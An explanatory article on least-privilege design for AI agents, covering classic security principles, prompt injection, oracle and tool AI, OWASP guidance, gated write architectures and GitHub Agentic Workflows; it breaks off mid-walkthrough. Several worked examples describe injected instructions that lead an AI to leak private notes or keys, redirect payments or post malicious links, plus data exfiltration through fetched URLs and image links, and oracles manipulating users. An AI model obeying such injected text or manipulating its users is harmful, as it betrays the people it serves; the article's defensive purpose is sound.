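# Least-privilege design for AI components that hold no keys, signing rights or state-changing access

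## Privilege, authority and keys: the background

Least-privilege design for AI components means building software around a language model so that the model can change as little as possible on its own. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, code repositories, databases and payment systems, and someone has to decide what the model may do in each one. The strictest view is that the model should hold no passwords or keys and be unable to change anything outside its own workspace. It reads and recommends, and a person or another program acts. Critics think this gives up too much useful work. Some would let the model submit changes for another component to make, and others would give it narrow permissions that soon expire.

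Two weaknesses of language models motivate this discussion: they make mistakes on their own, and outsiders can steer them through the text they read. Computer security has dealt with faulty and hijacked programs since the 1960s, and most of the ideas in the dispute come from papers far older than the models.

### How a model comes to act

A model cannot post a comment or move money by itself. It can do so when ordinary software, called the harness, runs it in a loop, passes on its tool requests and returns the results. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with a small task in which a user types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a service where programmers store code and track faults and tasks.

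In a typical set-up, the harness sends the model that sentence along with descriptions of the available tools. The model emits text that includes a tool request, which gives the tool's name, the issue number and the comment's text in a format the harness's programmers fixed beforehand. The harness extracts the tool request, builds a web request from it, attaches a credential and sends it to GitLab, which checks the credential and stores the comment. The harness then adds GitLab's reply to the model's text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model emits an answer with no tool request.

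A comment stored in GitLab is a state change, meaning a lasting effect outside the model's own workspace. Deletions, messages, payments and grants of access are state changes too. A system accepts a request for such a change because it comes with a credential, a secret such as a password, token or API key. GitLab doesn't receive the user's prompt or the model's reasoning, so it carries out any requested operation the credential is valid for, even if nobody wanted it.

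Where a credential is stored affects how easily it can leak. The crudest method is to paste the key into the prompt. The model can then repeat it in any output, and copies accumulate in logs. An environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, keeps the key out of the model's text at first. But many agents have a tool for running shell commands, and one short command prints every such variable, including the key, into the model's text. Developers can also keep the key in the harness's memory or a configuration file, so that the harness attaches it only after the model has produced its request. This works as long as none of the model's tools can reach that memory or file. Another option is to store the key in a separate service, called a credential broker, which adds it to approved requests and never returns it.

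Each of these moves keeps the secret further from the model. This helps because a stolen key can be used from anywhere until its owner revokes it, whereas an attacker who steers an agent can cause only the requests that the tools and the broker allow. But an attacker can still steer the agent wherever the key is kept, and if the broker approves a request to delete a repository, the repository will be deleted.

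### Principles from 1975

The standard vocabulary for judging such arrangements comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They argued that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, but that following these principles made flaws fewer and less serious. Half of the principles come up constantly in arguments about AI components.

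Under least privilege, the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, since a faulty program can misuse only the privileges it has. Saltzer and Schroeder add that when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to investigate.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes a designer's mistakes easier to discover, because a legitimate user who is wrongly refused will soon complain, while access that should have been forbidden may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Limiting an agent to a list of permitted tools follows the principle, whereas blocking only a list of dangerous commands goes against it.

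Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is difficult with language models.

Separation of privilege requires two keys to open one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes. When different people or programs hold the keys, deceiving only one of them is not enough to open it.

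Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", not laws, and that a violation is a reason to look harder at a design. They also warned that a system becomes much harder to reason about when permissions change at the request of running programs, a concern that applies directly to agents. In their example, finding out whether O'Hara could get at file X requires checking whether he has access now, then whether he may change who has access, then whether he may change who may change it, and so on.

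### Privilege separation

The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to programs that need great power for a small part of their work and face hostile input during the rest. OpenSSH, free software for logging in to remote computers, was one such program. Its server needed the rights of the superuser, the Unix account that may do anything, throughout each session, so a single exploitable bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

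*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes an OpenSSH server split into two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused user ID, with an empty directory as its entire file system. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to its parent process, the monitor. The monitor checks whether the request is valid at that stage of the login and, if so, carries it out and returns the result. At the start, the child may request only the mathematical parameters for the key exchange and a signature, once each. The set of valid requests changes as the login proceeds. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down.

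Later designs for AI components copy the signature request more closely than any other detail. The server proves its identity with a private signing key that must never leak. Provos and colleagues warn against any interface that would export such a key to the child. Instead, the child submits the data and gets back a signature. An attacker in full control of the child could obtain a signature this way, but not the key.

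To add privilege separation to OpenSSH, the team changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 more. A login with compression then took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and about two thirds of the code, libraries included, ran without privilege. The team reviewed known holes in OpenSSH, including an integer overflow in the handling of network packets and a fault in an outside compression library, and found that the split contained them. They also estimated that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privilege, but this assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code, and they call it a back-of-the-envelope figure. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

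Many AI designers now propose a similar split, with a language model in the child's place and a small program holding the credentials in the monitor's. The monitor's task was simpler in one respect, because the login protocol specifies which requests make sense at each stage, and an agent's work seldom comes with such a specification. One limit of the original split also applies to the AI version. After login, the child holds all the rights of the user who logged in, so an attacker who takes it over then can do whatever that user can.

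### The confused deputy

An exposed component that never handles the key can still send requests to the program that does. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about how such requests can go wrong.

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics in one of them. The compiler also let users name a file to receive optional debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing file, and a user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

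The user never had the right to write to that file. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and had no way to state which it was using for a given write. He rejects the obvious patches. The compiler could not refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there, and it could not keep a list of sensitive files, because the list would need revising whenever someone added a file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody added the licence.

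Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no such capability for it to give.

The trouble at Tymshare arose because the compiler's licence applied to every write it made, whatever the write was for. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up to it. Unix files work this way. A program that opens a file presents no credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Most coding agents on a developer's own machine work this way too. *Zero Ambient Authority*, an article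 by the vendor grith, points out that the agent inherits the user's whole session, with every file the account can read and every network address the machine can reach. The article promotes grith's security proxy for such agents, but on this point it only describes how operating systems treat any program.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), show the alternative with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names, and since the user might type any names, it needs access to everything the user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the program a direct connection to each. The program needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all the user's rights.

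### Permission and authority

Hardy's user could destroy a file that he had no right to touch. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority helps describe this case. Permission is what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, while authority is every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having the permission.

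An administrator can look up permissions, but determining authority also requires knowing how the programs in between behave. From the arrangement of permissions alone, one can conclude only that Bob will never get at the file or that he might. Knowing what Alice's program does gives a tighter bound on his authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of these bounds, but the informal versions are enough for the arguments about AI.

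Miller and Shapiro also point out that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle asks for the least permission or the least authority, and that the two differ enormously. A language model with no credentials has no permission to change anything outside its workspace, but its authority is whatever people and programs will do because of its output. If a short program with fixed rules reads that output, an engineer can inspect the rules and set a bound on the model's authority. The bound is much harder to state if the reader is a busy person who approves most of what arrives.

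### Prompt injection, and why least privilege is harder for a model

Language models are unusually prone to becoming confused deputies because the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything the tools fetch all reach the model as text. Prompt injection is text in that material that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a stranger adds a line to issue 745 telling any AI that reads it to post the project's private notes as a comment. An agent asked only to summarise the issue may post the notes, using the user's credential.

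Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents need to be able to take instructions from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour. An agent that reads issue 745 and finds that it depends on another issue may properly decide to summarise both. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads scripts from elsewhere, which they handle by tracking each script's source and confining what it can access. For an agent, the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and the available confinement is at best probabilistic.

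Training a model to resist injected instructions only changes how likely an attack is to succeed. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails. They contrast it with the processor bit that marks a region of memory as data, which always stops that data from running as code. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component that behaves probabilistically. This is a strong reason to enforce limits outside the model, through credentials and ordinary programs.

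Somebody still has to decide what the limits are. An Android app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether it needs them. An agent's task is described only by a sentence from the user. For the comment on issue 745, least privilege means permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then types "summarize issue 745 for me", the agent should lose permission to write. But by then its context may include text that strangers wrote on the page, and a program that works out the new permissions from that context can be manipulated too. Wiping the context and starting again is safer, but the agent loses everything it had learned.

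It is harder to know in advance what authority an agent will need than what a fixed program will need, but the difference is one of degree. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that even for conventional software, the right amount of authority becomes clear only when someone makes a request. For example, nobody can list beforehand all the files that a user will want to copy with the `cp` command. But a request to `cp` names its files exactly, while a request to an agent may be vague and leave the agent to work out the details as it goes.

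Complete mediation is also harder to achieve when an agent operates a web browser. The agent emits clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, where the operation is visible.

### A ladder of access

Research on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, offers a convenient scale for how much access a model gets. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, reviewed 317 works and sorted the ways of connecting agents to these ledgers into five categories: read-only analytics, simulation and intent generation, delegated execution, autonomous signing, and multi-agent workflows. The last category concerns the number of agents rather than their access, but the other four form a scale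 that applies fairly well to ordinary systems.

| Level | What the model does | What makes the change | With a supplier's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | Reads data and reports on it | A person, if anyone | The model reports that the invoice matches the order |
| Preparing an intent | Writes a structured request for a specific change | A separate holder of the credential | The model fills in payee and amount; a payment program checks them and pays |
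| Delegated execution | Acts directly, within limits that someone else set | The agent, with a limited credential | The agent pays approved suppliers up to a weekly sum |
| Autonomous signing | Authorises changes at its own discretion | The agent, with control of a signing key | The agent signs any payment from the account |

An ordinary web service can restrict an API key to certain operations, but Algithami stresses that whoever holds the private key to blockchain assets has full control of them, and that nobody can reverse a finalised transaction. Custodians have therefore turned to schemes that divide signing power among several parties.

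The ladder measures a model's permissions, which may not match its authority. If a finance director always takes the advice of a model on the lowest level, that model may cause more money to move than one with a token that lets it spend up to fifty dollars.

None of the three positions in the dispute would give a model free use of a signing key. Under the read-and-recommend view, the model has read-only access, and anything it drafts goes to a person and has no effect until that person acts. Under the second position, the model can prepare intents, which are proposals that a gate (a program that is not a model) allows, refuses or escalates. An executor with the write credential carries out the allowed proposals. Under the third, delegated execution, the agent itself holds scoped tokens, which are credentials that work only for named operations on named resources and for a limited time.

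## The view that a model should only read and recommend

Under the strictest of the three positions, no model output causes a state change unless a person independently acts on it. This applies to all output, including mistakes, invented facts, deliberate deception and the results of injected instructions. "Independently" means that the person is free to refuse and makes the change with their own credential. A clerk meets this condition by reading a model's advice about a supplier's invoice, then logging in to the bank and paying. If the clerk instead writes a script to pay whatever the model recommends, the condition is not met, even though the model's own access is the same.

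This guarantee is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty, competence or resistance to injection. An invoice might contain an instruction in white text for any AI that reads it to send the money to another account. The instruction may fool the model completely, but the model has no payment tool or bank credential, so the worst it can do is recommend the wrong account. An engineer can confirm this without testing the model, by listing the credentials and connections its tools can use. The result still holds when the company replaces the model with a new one. A test of how often a model resists injected text goes out of date much faster, since it covers only one model and the attacks the testers thought of.

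A model that can only read and recommend needs no list of permitted changes, although somebody must still decide what it may read. By contrast, a gate needs rules that separate good changes from bad ones, and a scoped token needs someone to predict which operations a task will require. The read-only model's mistakes are also only text, so a person who notices one can ignore it. This matters most where nobody can undo a change, as with a payment on a blockchain.

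The guarantee covers only state changes. People may still follow bad advice, and an answer may disclose something the model has read.

### Tool AI, oracle AI and Scientist AI

Years before language models could use tools, writers on AI safety proposed limiting AI to giving advice. They were mostly thinking of systems far more capable than people, and they wanted more than a restriction on access.

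The term "tool AI" apparently goes back to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay arguing that tools will lose out to agents. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which planned routes much better than he could. Under his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both kinds of AI start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, its probable intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. For example,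 an AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, killing everybody and curing every disease. A tool would show both and let the user choose.

Tool AI is therefore partly about what the user sees. A model with no credentials that replies only "pay this invoice" satisfies the access restriction, but the clerk reading it learns nothing about the alternatives or the consequences.

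Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post that getting the mathematics of a very advanced tool right is not much easier than getting an agent right, and that the two would go wrong in much the same way. He didn't deny that a tool might be somewhat safer. Another commenter thought driving directions were probably fine to follow, but worried that someone who follows a large and complicated plan without understanding it could cause something they never intended. A system administrator wrote that once a program answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The clerk in the earlier example might end up writing the payment script in the same way, and restricting the model's own credentials would not prevent it.

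A model with read-only access is almost the same as an oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Oracles are usually thought safer because, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains, they can influence the world only through their users. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found that even such a limited system was a considerable challenge to control. As *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument, isolation offers little guarantee if the AI's aims conflict with those of its users.

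Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers, and they expect very intelligent ones to be good at it. They propose two designs to prevent this. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it, so it has nothing to gain by trying to influence a reader. A low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only a little information, which limits its ability to persuade.

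Removing a model's credentials does not by itself produce either design. The concern also applies to ordinary language models, even if they have no goals of their own, because an attacker can inject text that gives them one. The low-bandwidth idea is easy to adopt. A model that may answer only "matches the order" or "does not match" can still be wrong, but it can't try to persuade the clerk or add a bank account number to its reply.

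*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the proposal that goes furthest beyond restricting access. It describes three pillars of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. It argues that an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Taking away a model's credentials reduces its affordances but doesn't eliminate them, because, as the paper points out, even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through its human operators.

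The "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have few ways to act on the world and no goals. It combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories to explain the available observations and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Given the world model, each query has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose a response to steer the reader. Some forecasts change the outcome they predict, as when an election forecast sways voters. To deal with this, the researchers suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect.

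Unlike the Scientist AI, an ordinary language model is usually trained to pursue goals, through instruction tuning and human feedback, and it can phrase any answer in countless ways. Removing its write access changes neither. But anyone can apply an access restriction to an existing model today, while the full Scientist AI remains a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and that researchers have so far tried the training methods only on short theories in particular domains.

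Even a Scientist AI would need limits on what other software does with its output. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having another program do it. They also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from another AI's planned action, with software blocking the action if the estimate is too high. A low estimate would let the action proceed without human review, which the strict read-and-recommend position doesn't allow.

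### OWASP on excessive agency

Security practitioners give similar advice but are much less concerned with the model's goals. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. In the current edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

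OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the same causes in the 2026 edition.

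OWASP illustrates excess functionality, permissions and autonomy with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer has chosen an extension that can send messages as well as read them, so a malicious email can trick the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could fix the excess functionality by using an extension that only reads mail, and the excess permissions by logging in to the mail service with a read-only grant. To reduce autonomy, the developer could require the user to review every draft and press "send". With all three fixes, the assistant would follow the read-and-recommend position almost exactly.

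But OWASP doesn't recommend this for every application. It advises granting the minimum access a task needs, so a model whose task includes writing may write. OWASP asks for human approval only before high-impact actions. It agrees with the strict position mainly about where to put the defences. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the leaders of the 2026 project advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone does manipulate the model.

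The rise to third place mostly reflects expert opinion, since practitioners' votes still made up three quarters of each score. For the first time, the project also compared those votes with a record of incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. On incident numbers alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP says teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were smaller than practitioners think.

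Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize and one of the people ReversingLabs interviewed, objected to the emphasis on limits. He argued that restricting an AI's agency also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. This is a real drawback of the strict position. He added that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on each run. That is a better argument against gates and approval rules than against read-only access, since a model that can't act has no actions to approve.

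### Drafting a transaction without the key

Delaroche (2025), in *Using MCP with Web3*, describes a way for a model to help with cryptocurrency payments without having the private key. Delaroche is an architect at Google Cloud, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. He calls the design the transaction-crafter model, and it works as follows:

1. The user types a request, such as "swap my ETH for USDC", which means exchanging ether for a digital coin pegged to the dollar.
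2. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, interprets the request and calls a function that builds the transaction. The result is a structured record of what the user would be agreeing to, with no signature.
3. The agent returns this record to the front end, the part of the application that runs on the user's side. The front end contains no language model. It extracts the transaction from the agent's reply and passes it to MetaMask, the user's wallet software.
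4. The wallet shows the transaction in a pop-up window.
5. If the user approves, the wallet signs the transaction with the private key and sends it to the network. If the user declines, nothing happens.

An attacker who takes over the model at the second step can make it build any transaction, including one that sends the user's whole balance to a stranger. The blockchain will not accept that transaction without a signature, and the agent can't produce one. The wallet also works from the transaction itself, so if the model describes a theft as a routine swap, the pop-up should still show the user a transfer to an unfamiliar address.

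How much this helps depends on whether the user can understand the pop-up. Delaroche describes a user who asks to swap 500 dollars for the token UNI. An agent might sell UNI instead of buying it, accept a bad price or buy the wrong UNI token. A careful user would probably notice the first mistake, but the last could look right to anyone who doesn't check the token's address. Delaroche advises users to check every transaction twice, but he reports no trial of how well they spot errors. His sample application is only a demonstration, and he tested it with funds from a public "faucet" for developers.

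In the agent-controlled model, which he describes in the same article, the agent has its own wallet, and the company that hosts the agent holds the private keys. The user sends a chosen sum to the agent's address, and the agent can then trade, buy and pay without asking until the money runs out. The agent could lose the money through a poor strategy or send it to an unauthorised address, and a thief who broke into the host's systems could take the keys. The user can lose no more than the sum deposited, but has no chance to refuse a payment made from it.

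Some developers run the agent on their own machine and give it their private key. Most MCP servers for cryptocurrency are designed for this setup, but Delaroche recommends it only for tests. He says a server that can already prepare and sign a transaction needs only a small change to return it unsigned. He still sees a place for agents with wallets, because agents that pay one another for services will need their own money.

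Delaroche also mentions that a separate "signer agent" could sign the crafted transactions. The first agent would have no more access than before, but its proposals would go to another component instead of the person who controls the wallet. The read-and-recommend guarantee depends on that person, so it would no longer hold.

### What makes read-only access real

The system that holds the data has to enforce read-only access by refusing any write request from the model. A prompt instruction not to change anything is not enough, because injected text can override it.

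Databases offer several ways to do this. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents*, documentation from a company that hosts databases, describes four kinds of protection:

| Protection | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Project instructions | A file tells the agent which databases are in live use and not to write to them | The agent can ignore the file |
| Read-only mode | The company's software blocks tools that make changes, and the server rejects writes | The setting may cover only live databases, or someone may switch it off |
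| A read-only role | The agent logs in under an account that may run `SELECT` queries, which fetch data, on chosen tables | The agent may find a more powerful account's password |
| A copy of the data | The agent works on a replica, or on a separate copy that it may alter and its owner later discards | The copy contains the same confidential data |

Tiger Data claims only that the instructions reduce mistakes. It recommends adding a read-only role as well, because the database enforces the restriction however the agent connects. In its system, a new read-only role can log in but can't read any table until someone grants access, so a forgotten grant causes an error instead of a leak. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this fail-safe default.

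The role protects data only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent with a shell on a developer's laptop may be able to read the administrator's saved password or change the setting that turns on read-only mode. Connectors that use one powerful account for everybody cause a similar problem. In one of OWASP's examples, an extension meant to read the current user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's files. OWASP recommends that the extension act under the user's own identity, with only the rights it needs, and that the system receiving the request decide whether to allow it.

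Unlike the other protections, a copy of the database makes some writes harmless instead of forbidding them. It also keeps a model's heavy queries from slowing down the main database, which they can do even if they only read data.

### When reading changes something

An operation can look like a read and still change something. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` query can call a stored function (a small program inside the database) that deletes records. The function normally runs with the caller's rights, so a role without write grants can't use it to delete anything. But the function's owner can set it to run with the owner's rights instead, and then the agent's query can destroy data that the agent has no permission to access. Hardy's compiler had the same fault. A read-only session prevents this because the server rejects the deletion even inside a function, which is a good reason to use the session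 setting and the restricted role together.

Web requests cause trouble more often. Fetching a page sends a request to someone else's server, and the server's owner decides what that request does. Opening a link in an email may confirm a subscription or cancel a booking. The request can also carry data. If an attacker injects instructions to fetch an address that ends with the contents of a private note, and the model follows them, the attacker's server receives the note whatever page it returns, even though the model has used only a tool for reading web pages.

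A model with access to private data shouldn't have unrestricted internet access. OWASP advises developers to leave out URL fetching if the application doesn't need it, and to prefer narrow tools to open-ended ones. Blocking internet access at the network level gives stronger protection, because it also covers shell commands and any tool that someone adds later. If the model needs outside information, the developer can restrict it to a short list of sites or give it a stored collection of pages.

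Even a model with no tools may be able to leak data through the program that displays its answers. Many chat windows load images automatically. A model under an attacker's influence can include an image link whose address contains private data. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. ReversingLabs reports that the 2026 OWASP list now covers display software that fetches links automatically. To prevent this kind of leak, the developer has to stop the chat window from loading remote content, or allow it only from addresses that an attacker can't use.

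## The view that a model may propose changes which another component makes

Under the read-and-recommend position, a person has to carry out every change. That is reasonable for a large invoice, but less so for a software project that receives fifty bug reports a day and wants a label and a reply on each, because a maintainer who copies them all by hand saves little time. Sooner or later somebody connects the model's output to a program that acts on it, as the clerk did with the payment script.

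In the second position, the model still holds no write credential, but a gate and an executor can check its proposals against rules and turn them into changes without a person at each step. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) argues for this design over three alternatives: banning writes, which leaves agents as advisers; asking a person to approve every write, which creates a bottleneck; and giving agents broad write access, which accepts too much risk in exchange for convenience.

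The clerk's script pays whatever the model recommends. A payment gate could first check that the supplier is on the approved list, that the bank account matches the one on file, that the amount matches the order and that nobody has already paid the invoice. If hidden text in the invoice leads the model to propose a different account, the proposal fails the bank account check. The gate compares account numbers and never reads the invoice's prose, so the hidden text cannot affect this check. The gate also checks every proposal the same way, which a tired clerk may not do.

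In return, somebody has to write the rules, and any mistake that satisfies them takes effect with nobody looking.

### A formal model of the gate

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give this arrangement a mathematical form. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and are mainly concerned with agents that assist scientists. Their gate uses what they call a finite action calculus, F = (A, T, P, σ), with four parts:

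- A is a finite set of action types, such as "send email" or "pay invoice".
- T is a type system for the parameters. It might require an invoice number to be a whole number and an amount to be positive.
- P is a set of predicates, conditions that are either true or false, such as "this account matches the one on file".
- σ is a function that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns either allow or deny. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer.

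The model proposes an action by choosing it from the set A and filling in its parameters. A policy checker that contains no language model then evaluates the policy σ, which returns only allow or deny, even in doubtful cases. If the result is allow, a trusted adapter executes the action by translating it into a real request to the outside system, so the model never writes that request itself. To involve a person, the designer makes the user's confirmation a separate action type and has σ deny the risky action until the user has confirmed.

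The central theorem is that if a gate's σ is correct, deterministic, free of language models and applied to every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action that is outside A or for which σ returns deny.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. If every action passes through σ and only allowed actions run, then denied actions don't run. The theorem is still useful because its assumptions are what an engineer needs to verify. Complete mediation is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, since an agent that finds a stored password can use it to act without going through σ.

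The context also needs checking. Bhattarai and Vu say it includes the user's identity, the scope of the session and labels on the data. If a program takes any of these from the model's output, an attacker who controls the model can supply the values that make σ return allow.

The worked example is a research assistant that can retrieve and summarise documents, save notes and send email. A retrieved PDF contains hidden text telling the model to email the user's private login key to a stranger, and the model proposes to do so. Every piece of data carries a label, and the key is labelled "confidential". The gate denies the proposal because one predicate forbids confidential content in an email unless a separate, logged action has released it.

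This works only if the labels follow the data. A model can paraphrase a secret or spell it backwards, and no program can reliably recognise every version. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading something confidential as confidential too. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that this "over-tainting" makes a system less useful, and they do not claim to clean free text perfectly.

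They also distinguish authorisation from safety. Their architecture prevents actions that the policy forbids, but a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful, and so can the model on that user's behalf. The objection they take most seriously is that nobody can write a good enough gate, since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that the gate only has to enforce rules that people specify, and that occasionally blocking legitimate work is acceptable. This answers the objection about enforcement, but the amount of protection then depends on the quality of the rules. For example, a rule that permits payments under 500 dollars may permit a hundred of them in a row unless it also limits their number.

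The case for the architecture is theoretical. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for a future evaluation, including no forbidden actions on standard injection tests, wrongful blocks on fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks and a decision within 50 milliseconds, but they report no measurements against these targets.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has built a system like this, called GitHub Agentic Workflows. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs on temporary virtual machines, such as testing code whenever somebody changes it. The agents sort bug reports, investigate failed tests, write new tests and update documentation. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reported that the system left public preview on 28 October 2026 and covers every repository on github.com under the Free, Team and Enterprise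 plans.

Running an agent in GitHub Actions is dangerous by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that all the programs in a job share one zone of trust, with secrets in environment variables and files that any of them can read. GitHub's engineers assumed that the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would misuse even its legitimate channels, so they split the job up.

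The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the virtual machine. A firewall lets it reach only a list of permitted internet domains. The agent needs a paid account to call its language model, but a separate proxy holds the account's token and adds it to each call. Another container, the gateway, holds the credentials for the agent's tools. One of these tools is a server that can read issues, code and other data from GitHub but cannot change them. Coding agents also need compilers and other programs, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files, with empty folders in place of selected locations.

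The separation has limits. Code in the agent's container can still send requests through the model proxy, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to tell legitimate callers from others. The formal specification also permits a read-only token in the agent's environment, which is slightly weaker than the slogan of an agent with "zero secrets". It does require that the agent never hold a credential that can write.

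For writes, the agent gets a second server, called safe outputs. Its tools have names such as `add_comment` and `create_pull_request`, but calling one only adds a line to a file. A separate job with the write credential processes the file after the agent has stopped. The specification defines more than forty types of operation, and each workflow's author chooses which to enable. The enabled types form the finite set A of the formal model.

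### One comment, from issue to publication

Suppose a stranger opens issue 88 in a photo-editing project, reporting that the program crashes on large images. Hidden in the report is an instruction telling any AI to post a link to a fake "fix" under every open issue. The project's maintainer has set up a workflow that may post one comment per run, with links only to github.com. The comment then goes through these stages:

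1. Before any report arrives, the maintainer writes the agent's instructions in plain English, with the limits in a header. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions workflow, with read permissions for the agent's job and narrow write permissions for the job that will post the comment. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint of the settings, so that a later check can detect tampering.
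2. When the stranger opens the issue, an activation step checks whether that person may trigger the workflow. It then cleans the text. It disables mentions of other users, removes links to untrusted domains and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte. Instructions in ordinary words survive this.
3. The agent reads the issue and the relevant code through the read-only server. The hidden text fools it, and it calls `add_comment` with a reply that includes the malicious link, giving issue 12 as the destination.
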